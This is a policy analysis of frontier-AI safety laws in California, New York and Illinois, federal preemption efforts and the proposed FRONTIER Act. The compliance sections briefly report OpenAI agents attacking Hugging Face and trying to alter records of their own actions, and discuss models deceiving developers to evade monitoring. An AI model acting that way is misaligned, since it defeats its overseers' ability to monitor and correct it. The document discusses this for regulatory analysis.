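The experts published their report in June 2025. By July, SB 53 required developers to explain how they managed catastrophic risk but set no standard for how well they had to manage it, according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of the bill. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked for amendments. The Senate had already passed an earlier version by 37 votes to 0.

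Wiener had given up the duty of care, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, the required shutdown capability, the checks on customers of computing clusters and the supervisory board. The committee then tried to restore yearly audits, starting in 2030 so that there would be enough auditors, but legislators removed them before the bill passed.

Nobody has publicly claimed credit for that deletion, but a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813* (2026), suggests a likely reason. It quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and said auditors had no common standards, no professional rules and too few resources. The letter was about a different audit bill, so it is indirect evidence about the SB 53 deletion.

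At least one change made SB 53 stricter. In July 2025, its definition of catastrophic risk required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The final law lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to 50. However, it set the revenue threshold at $500 million, up from the $100 million the committee had proposed.

New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest rule after the legislature had passed it. In a comparison that summer, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that all the state bills had moved away from SB 1047's liability provisions, but RAISE would still have barred some releases. New York's governor can negotiate changes with legislative leaders before signing a bill, and the legislature then passes the changes separately. Governor Kathy Hochul did this, and the changes brought much of the act into line with SB 53, according to KPMG. Technology groups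 had campaigned against the bill, but the decisive bargaining was between Hochul and the legislative leaders.

Illinois copied the same model and added to it. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reports, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The three laws are very similar except for Illinois's audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists stronger channels for employees to raise concerns internally and a ban on local AI rules.

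| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| What they must publish | Safety plan and audit report, both redacted | Safety plan; a report on each new model | Safety plan; a report on each new model | Safety plan; a report on each new model; audit summary |
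| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Largest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
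| New right for victims to sue | No | No | No | No |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Even SB 1047 would not have let victims sue under its terms. It would have let the state sue a developer for carelessness and claim damages, a power the new laws leave out. Victims can still bring ordinary negligence suits, and the new laws might help them. A victim's lawyer can now show a jury that a developer broke its published plan, or that the plan was much weaker than its rivals' plans.

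Under the Illinois law, an auditor will see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. Audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

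The auditor checks whether a company complies with its own safety plan, so it can fault the company for breaking the plan but not for setting a reckless limit in it. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance, but with the law itself, which would have required companies to take reasonable care.

Three state laws may be enough to set a national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. This makes sense for safety plans, because a developer has little reason to write a separate one for each state. Federal preemption could still override all three laws.

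### California starts with the auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two bills that address the trade associations' complaint about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying "independent verification organisations", which assess AI models and must be independent of the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the system as voluntary, so no frontier developer has to hire one of these organisations.

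Industry groups had opposed even this. TechNet said that Ohio and Connecticut were working on similar but distinct schemes, and that developers would face conflicting best practices. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill had a seven-member commission set standards, arguing that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The objection was reasonable, and by the time Newsom signed the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency was in charge of the scheme and would convene working groups of outside experts.

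Encode and the Secure AI Project offered to support SB 813 if legislators amended it. Encode wanted the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners, so that no governor could control the standards alone. The committee agreed to let the legislature appoint two.

The two laws don't require audits, but they make audits harder to oppose. Opponents could say in 2025 that qualified auditors did not exist. That objection will be weaker once the state has a register of them, and a later bill could make audits compulsory for frontier developers. Lau and colleagues report that another California law, which Newsom signed the same week, already requires operators of companion chatbots to have outside child-safety audits.

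### The campaign in Republican states

Encode and the Secure AI Project have also promoted safety-plan laws in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. The fullest account, the Washington Examiner's hostile *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), argues that two groups with left-wing ties are dividing these states from the Trump administration, which opposes such laws.

In Nebraska, the two groups hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other in early January 2026. A Republican introduced their preferred bill on January 15. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, which the newspaper considers a lot for one state. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who introduced a similar bill days later. Encode also paid for a poll that found broad support for the Utah bill, and cited the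 results in a mass texting campaign. Although the groups are based in Washington and San Francisco, they run an organisation called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of the group's money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire. The Secure AI Project does not publish its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker of the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz.

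Encode replied that it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The Secure AI Project said it supports legislators of both parties. It also said that the public overwhelmingly favours guardrails, and that this probably explains why so many officials approach the group first.

The newspaper's evidence shows that the two groups coordinated closely and helped bring these bills forward, but not that they bought anyone's vote. Advocates normally hire lobbyists before a bill appears and give money to legislators who already agree with them, so the timing is consistent with either ordinary advocacy or vote-buying. Conservative voters may still reasonably want to know who funds a group with "Tennesseans" in its name, and the Secure AI Project could tell them by naming its donors.

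The campaign had produced few laws by the summer. The Illinois act that Pritzker signed in July was only the third comprehensive frontier-model law in the country, so none of the three Republican-led states had passed one by then.

### Compliance so far

Only SB 53 was in force during 2026, and that year's best-known incident, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, is a poor test of its reporting rule. The bill's July 2025 draft made a loss of control reportable if it caused death, injury or property damage, but the final law left out property damage. The attack injured nobody, so it would not be reportable as a loss of control.

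The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, so a prosecutor could argue that the rule applied, though the company could argue that nothing it saw had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

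OpenAI went public a day after it found evidence that its agents were responsible, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows, but it took much longer to notice the problem. The deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time. SB 1047 would have started its 72-hour deadline when the developer knew enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The alarm of June 27 might therefore have started the 72 hours before the main attack began on July 8. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers notify the organisations their models break into, which suggests that it too saw a gap in the law.

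SB 53 also lets a developer rewrite its safety plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under the law, a developer could still make a rewrite like OpenAI's in August, but would have to disclose it.

The most aggressive state actions after the July attack came from Alabama and Florida, which have no frontier-model law. Both states used other powers, so their actions don't show how well the new frontier-model laws work.

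### A defeat or a first step?

Supporters of strict rules can fairly call the outcome a defeat. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener warned that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". SB 53 makes a company's commitments enforceable, but the company still chooses them. The penalties also shrank. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation that caused harm, a hundred times the maximum in Illinois. No state has since passed a duty of care or a ban on unreasonably risky releases.

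The case for calling it a first step starts with SB 1047, which Mowshowitz, a supporter, described as centrally a transparency bill because its main effect would have been to make companies write, publish and follow a safety plan. The later laws kept that requirement, and three states adopted the same basic model in about ten months. By the time Illinois acted, OpenAI and Anthropic were supporting a law with compulsory audits, a requirement that had been removed from SB 53 the year before. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published safety plans.

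The second reading is more persuasive except on liability. In 2024 the sponsors held out for a duty of care and got no law. The narrower approach gave them one law in force and two more on the way, and Illinois has shown that a state can add requirements to it. But the additions so far concern how outsiders check a company's promises. It is harder to say whether a state can also set the level of risk a company may accept, because the industry fought that power in SB 1047, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to concede it in Illinois.

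## Should federal law override state AI laws?

Congress could override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single statute. Supporters of preemption tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to block state AI laws, and failed both times. President Trump has since pursued the same goal with lawsuits and threats to withhold grants, but by late November 2026 he had not removed any of the three laws. There is a reasonable case for replacing them with one national law if its requirements are at least as strong. The case for a broader ban on state AI laws is weak, because the ban would also stop states from responding to future dangers.

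### What Congress can do and a president can't

Two Supreme Court cases about California pork show how much the fate of a state law can depend on what Congress has passed. In 2012 the court threw out California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because a federal meat inspection law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. In 2023 it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. Congress had passed no law on how farmers must house pigs, so pork producers could challenge the ban only under the Constitution.

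They had relied on the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer that states may not discriminate against that trade or burden it excessively, even when Congress has not acted. An AI developer that challenged a frontier-model law would face the same difficulty as the pork producers, since the three laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. But it would get some help from a 2025 ruling in which a federal appeals court found that a Minnesota law on generic drug prices probably went too far by regulating sales "wholly outside of Minnesota", according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025). This objection is stronger against Illinois's law than California's, because most of the leading developers are based in California.

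When Congress overrides state law, the wording of the federal law can determine how much state law survives. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) compares the usual wordings. A federal law that displaced state laws "relating to" AI would remove any state law connected to AI, while one that displaced only laws that "expressly" regulate AI would leave in place any that did not mention AI by name.

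A president has weaker tools than Congress for overriding state laws, because an executive order instructs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures. For that reason, Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) mocked headlines announcing that Trump had blocked the states. According to JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*, Trump's order can stop a state law only after the Commerce Department identifies the law and refers it to the Justice Department, the Justice Department sues, and a court agrees to stop the state from enforcing it.

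The federal government can also use grants to put pressure on states. Congress pushed states into raising the drinking age to 21 by threatening to withhold highway money, but a president may generally impose only conditions that Congress has authorised. Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reports that experts therefore doubted Trump could tie broadband money to state AI laws, though they were not certain that states would sue. Even a legally doubtful threat can work, because a state might prefer to soften a law rather than risk the money during a long case.

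### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's tax and budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the whole bill 215 to 214. Bullock points out that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

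Senate budget rules require each provision to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium on state AI laws as a condition on broadband grants. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, objected that it would endanger state laws protecting children and musicians. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for such laws, but she soon decided the exceptions were too weak and proposed removing the moratorium. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, opposed.

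The 99 votes to remove the moratorium exaggerate the opposition to preemption in principle, because Cruz himself voted for removal after his deal collapsed. The vote is still good evidence that the moratorium could not pass.

Republican leaders tried again in November, when they considered adding a bar on state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump supported them on November 18. A week later, nearly three dozen state attorneys general urged Congress to reject the bar, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit with money from Elon Musk and other donors, bought advertisements supporting it. In them, the group blamed "liberal states" for losing the AI race to China and told viewers not to leave Governor Newsom in charge. Congress left the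 provision out of the final bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

In his order, signed December 11, 2025, Trump directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Attorney General Pam Bondi set it up in a Justice Department memo of January 9, 2026. The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with federal law, or use any other legal theory she approves.

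The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by March 11. The list had to include at least those laws that make AI models change truthful answers and those that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States*. The disclosure category could include California's SB 53, because it mostly governs what developers must publish or report. States with laws on the list would lose access to the broadband money left over after they had paid to build networks. JD Supra's *March 2026* puts that money at about $21 billion, roughly half of the federal programme.

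The order's exemptions for state rules on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI applied only to the federal law that White House advisers were told to propose to Congress. They did not stop the task force from suing over such rules. The White House did say that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to Fortune (2026).

Officials were slow to carry out the order. The Commerce Department had still not published its list in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The most important result by then was the March 20 legislative framework, which Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) describes as a four-page starting point for Congress.

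In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal consumer protection law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind judges, who would decide for themselves whether a company could obey both laws.

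### What the Justice Department has done in court

The administration began with Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order had named. The law required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Musk's company xAI sued over it on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. The department's move was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer.

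The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The law would have required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people by race or sex, but it excused some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department did not raise interstate commerce in its complaint or say whether the suit was the task force's work. The equal protection argument would be of little use against SB 53, which has nothing to do with race or sex.

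On April 27 a federal judge stopped Colorado from punishing violations of its AI law until two weeks after he ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* (2026) reports. Colorado replaced the law before the judge had to decide whether it was constitutional. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder law based on giving people notice. The lawsuit made the old law harder to keep, but Colorado politicians had been trying to amend or delay it before xAI sued, so the federal government was not solely responsible for the change.

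The second case is in tension with the White House's promise to spare laws that protect the public. In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with 197 legislators in favour and one against. A company can owe up to $500,000 for breaking the ban, even if it did not intend the result. xAI sued in July on free speech grounds. According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the Justice Department filed a statement in the case on August 18. The department took no position on whether the judge should suspend the law, but argued that the ban went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

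On September 4, the judge refused to suspend the ban. He thought xAI would have sued sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). On October 2, an appeals court temporarily put the law on hold, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The hold does not settle whether the law is constitutional.

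Neither case concerned a frontier-model law, and at the end of November it was uncertain whether the task force would win a ruling before Congress passed a statute. The order did not deter state legislators much. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Illinois followed in July. The Justice Department has since created a separate task force to coordinate its enforcement against AI misuse (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

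### The bargain in the Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years and, in return, imposed federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Obernolte had supported the ten-year moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill.

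Many of the federal draft's duties, including the safety plans and the deadlines for reporting incidents, came from California's SB 53, some almost word for word. But the federal penalty could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. If a company broke its safety plan for 30 days and a court treated this as one violation, the company could owe $30 million under the draft and $1 million under SB 53.

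The audits would also have been stronger than those in Illinois. CAISI, the federal office that tests models, would license the auditors and could revoke their licences if they lost their independence. The auditors would assess both whether a developer followed its safety plan and whether the plan reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

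Bullock, who works on catastrophic AI risks, thought these provisions were the best federal framework anyone had proposed. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Federal officials could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. He cites xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general plan.

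The federal framework also had gaps. An auditor could find a company's precautions inadequate, but the draft did not clearly require the company to improve them. Its whistleblower section protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department would write the rules, had generally been sceptical of safety concerns.

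In exchange, the draft would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting its training goals, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It would leave in place general laws, ordinary lawsuits for damages, and rules on how people use AI.

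The line between regulating use and regulating development can be hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss suicide methods with children. The law's text regulates use, but a company might have to retrain its model to comply, which counts as development. In the 2012 pork case, the Supreme Court rejected California's argument that it was regulating sales rather than slaughterhouses, because a state could otherwise escape any federal bar by rewording its law. Bullock expects courts to treat AI laws the same way.

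| State law | Likely effect of the draft | Whose reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois | Federal duties replace them | Trahan's office |
| California's rule that developers summarise their training data | Overridden | Trahan's office |
| Texas's ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly overridden | Bullock |
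| Colorado's replacement law of May 2026 | Almost certainly overridden | Bullock |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Uncertain | Bullock |
| General consumer protection law | Survives | The draft's sponsors |

The draft would have left states with substantial powers, including the power to sue AI companies under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Eight states sued OpenAI under such laws in October 2026. They said the company had marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. But these general laws mainly punish companies for misleading or harming people, and do not require them to test their models.

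### Who rejected the bargain

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A commission of House Democrats said the bill did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock replied that nobody had introduced a stronger framework.

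Other opponents thought the federal duties were too heavy. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). NetChoice objected to the audits. Labour groups were unhappy too, although more than a dozen sections of the draft dealt with the workforce.

Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors narrowed the bar on state laws. He thought most safety advocates would support the bill, or stop opposing it, if it overrode state laws only on subjects it regulated. The sponsors moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which limits the bar to risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states exceed the federal rules.

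### Do differing state laws cause the harm?

The White House defended the December order by pointing to more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills die. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global, or about one for every seven bills. That was still over 50% more than in 2024, so companies are right that state law is growing quickly. But the count includes laws on deepfakes, chatbots and government purchasing. Only two laws signed in 2025, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. A few others restrict developers more narrowly, such as the Texas ban.

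The two frontier laws, and the Illinois law that followed, barely conflict. When a developer discovers a serious incident that puts nobody's life in danger, New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. A single report sent to all three states within 72 hours could satisfy them all if it contained the details each requires. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state made developers publish test results that another made them keep secret. That could happen as more states legislate, but it is a better reason for a federal law against conflicting duties than for a bar on additional ones.

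The Great American AI Act, like Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, would have left states free to regulate uses of AI, so it would have helped a few very large developers much more than it helped start-ups.

A better argument for national rules is that one state's training requirements affect people in every state. Two Republican members of Congress complained that the RAISE Act made New York a "de facto national regulator". People in Texas cannot vote for New York's legislators, yet they may bear the costs of a New York law through the model they use. This complaint is weak against rules on particular uses, because companies can often change a product in one state. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI altered its chatbot Grok in Minnesota after the state's ban took effect.

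However, the danger crosses state lines too. A model developed in Texas could help someone attack a hospital in New York, whose residents cannot vote for Texas legislators either. This is a reason for Congress to pass a strong national law on frontier safety, but it does not justify removing state protections while Congress has nothing to replace them with.

The classic defence of state laws is that states are laboratories, where legislators can try an idea before the whole country adopts it. The draft supports this argument, since so much of it comes from SB 53. But the three states have mostly copied one another, and only California's law was in force in 2026, so legislators have so far learned more about which rules can pass than about which ones prevent accidents. Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, would be the first test of a different rule. A three-year bar enacted early in 2027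 would last until 2030 and prevent the first two years of audits.

Safety groups most fear that a weak federal law will replace a strong state one. The Great American AI Act's duties were stronger on paper than those of any state in 2026, so it does not fit that description well. Its main drawback would have been preventing states from passing laws from 2027 through 2029. Three years is a long pause given how quickly state laws were changing. Illinois signed a law requiring audits only ten months after California signed SB 53, which did not require them.

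A ban on state AI laws may outlast its expiry date. In 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Companies would have the same reason to seek an extension for AI, and Congress might feel little urgency to strengthen the federal rules. A federal floor avoids this problem by letting states respond to new dangers in the meantime, though some differences between their laws would remain. If Congress insists on a federal ceiling, it could limit it to subjects where federal duties are already in force, so that states lose no protection while agencies write their rules.

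### Why conservatives joined the opposition

Republican opponents of preemption mostly want to protect their own states' laws. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking the power to regulate AI from the states "a subsidy to Big Tech". He said it would stop them from dealing with online censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, intellectual property violations, and data centres' demands on power and water, but he did not list catastrophic risk. Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas also opposed the attempt to override state laws through the defence bill.

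Their allies in the White House worry about different states. Trump warned that Democratic states would produce "Woke AI", and the advertisements for the defence bill attacked California. But a general bar on state AI laws would also apply to Republican-led states. According to Bullock, the wording that would cancel California's SB 53 would also cancel the Texas ban.

A narrow bill could divide this coalition. Bullock expects child-safety advocates to drop their opposition if Congress leaves their laws alone, and some Republicans might do the same. Other Republicans object to any loss of state power. They have also had another reason for caution since the November election, because Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and will have the most say in writing any national standard that replaces Republican states' laws.

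## What would the bills in Congress make developers do?

The most detailed proposal for a national standard is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026. It would make every frontier developer report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger companies would have to publish and follow safety plans, and the largest would have to let government-licensed outsiders judge whether those plans are good enough. Rival proposals differ mainly over who tests the models, how easily the government can block them, and what happens to state law. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December, and any bill not passed before its term ends in January will lapse.

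### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California also uses. It adds duties according to a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. The sponsors developed the bill as part of the same effort as the June draft of the Great American AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

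| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | A report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Safety plan; yearly audit; quarterly reports on internal use; registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator |

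*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. It also expects the spending test to catch secretive laboratories with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, which it describes as worth $32 billion. It probably won't, because a company moves up only if it passes the revenue test as well. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, where it would have to report incidents but would not need a safety plan or an auditor.

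Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This partly answers David Sacks's objection to a fixed threshold. But if better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### Incident reports

A developer releasing a new frontier model would have to publish the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's safety plan. It could black out trade secrets and security details, but would have to explain the omissions and give the government the full version. Companies in the lowest tier would not need a safety plan, so they might have few assessments to report.

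The FRONTIER Act's duty to report incidents is stricter than the one in California's SB 53, which makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. Its 72-hour reporting deadline would also start running as soon as the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

Both differences could have mattered when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack injured nobody and the deadline might have run from the company's internal alarm on June 27. OpenAI could have argued that the bill does not define loss of control, and that the company had not lost control of agents it could still shut down.

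After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the Democratic sponsors, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models as well as reporting escapes, and pushed for a committee vote on it in September, Kelley reported.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) raises another objection, that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The bill opens a confidential channel to the public, and employees could use it too, but only to report a critical safety incident. An employee who knew that a company was ignoring its safety plan could not use the channel, and the bill would not protect employees from being fired for speaking up.

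### Safety plans, audits and registration

Large developers would have to publish a safety plan and follow it, as under SB 53. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the plans, so a few general pages would probably no longer be enough. Each company would still choose its own risk thresholds, and the text does not clearly let the official reject one as too lax.

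Every year an outside auditor would check whether the company had followed its plan. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the findings. NetChoice had objected to the audits in the June draft because they might expose trade secrets. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict these auditors' copying and note-taking and require them to work on company premises. These restrictions address much of the objection, but they could make a thorough audit harder.

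Large developers would also have to report to the government, normally every three months, on catastrophic risks from models they use internally, such as the research prototype that led the July attack.

To build or run a frontier model, a large developer would have to keep a current statement on file that identifies the company and its main owners. This is a registration requirement rather than a licence, because the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. The fine for failing to file would be $10,000 a day, which is very little for a company with a billion-dollar AI budget. For most other violations, the maximum is $1 million a day.

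### Who decides whether a plan is good enough?

Like the auditors in Illinois, the yearly auditors could not fault a company for following a reckless plan. For the very largest developers, the bill therefore adds an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the government. It would assess the company's safety plan, monitoring and response to the risks it detects, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

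The evaluator would apply a cost-benefit test, under which precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. A precaution costing $1 billion that halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected damage, but the test wouldn't require it, because the model passes without it.

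A duty of reasonable care would probably require that precaution, because courts often ask whether a safer course was worth the burden. So the bill's test is surprisingly lenient towards very useful models. It also lets benefits to customers offset risks to people who never use the product.

The Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal to date and likes the flexibility that licensed evaluators provide. Under the bill, an evaluator could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, so evaluators would have to keep them up to date.

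The July text is weaker on what happens after a bad report. Suppose an evaluator reports on March 1 that a company's monitoring of internal tests is inadequate. The company has until March 15 to describe what it will do, and the evaluator then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The government receives the results by March 31. If the company still refuses to improve its monitoring, officials have no clear power to force it to unless the danger is imminent. The bill tells the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that instruction is in a passage about licensing evaluators, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to developers.

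The company would also choose and pay its evaluator, which would give the evaluator a reason to be lenient. The threat of losing its licence would discourage that. Officials would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Developers would get no such immunity, but the bill would give victims no new right to sue them. The evaluation duty could also start late, because it would begin only a year after the department licensed the first evaluator able to take on a client.

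### How the government could block a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". An evaluator that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem.

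A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the case. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to set out the evidence in writing and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison.

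Judges could review a final order, but they could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. A company might therefore lose the use of its model for about 45 days before a court considered whether the evidence justified the order. If the model brought in $10 billion a year, the company would lose about $1.2 billion in sales. Companies have good reason to dislike this, although waiting for a slow court could leave a dangerous model running.

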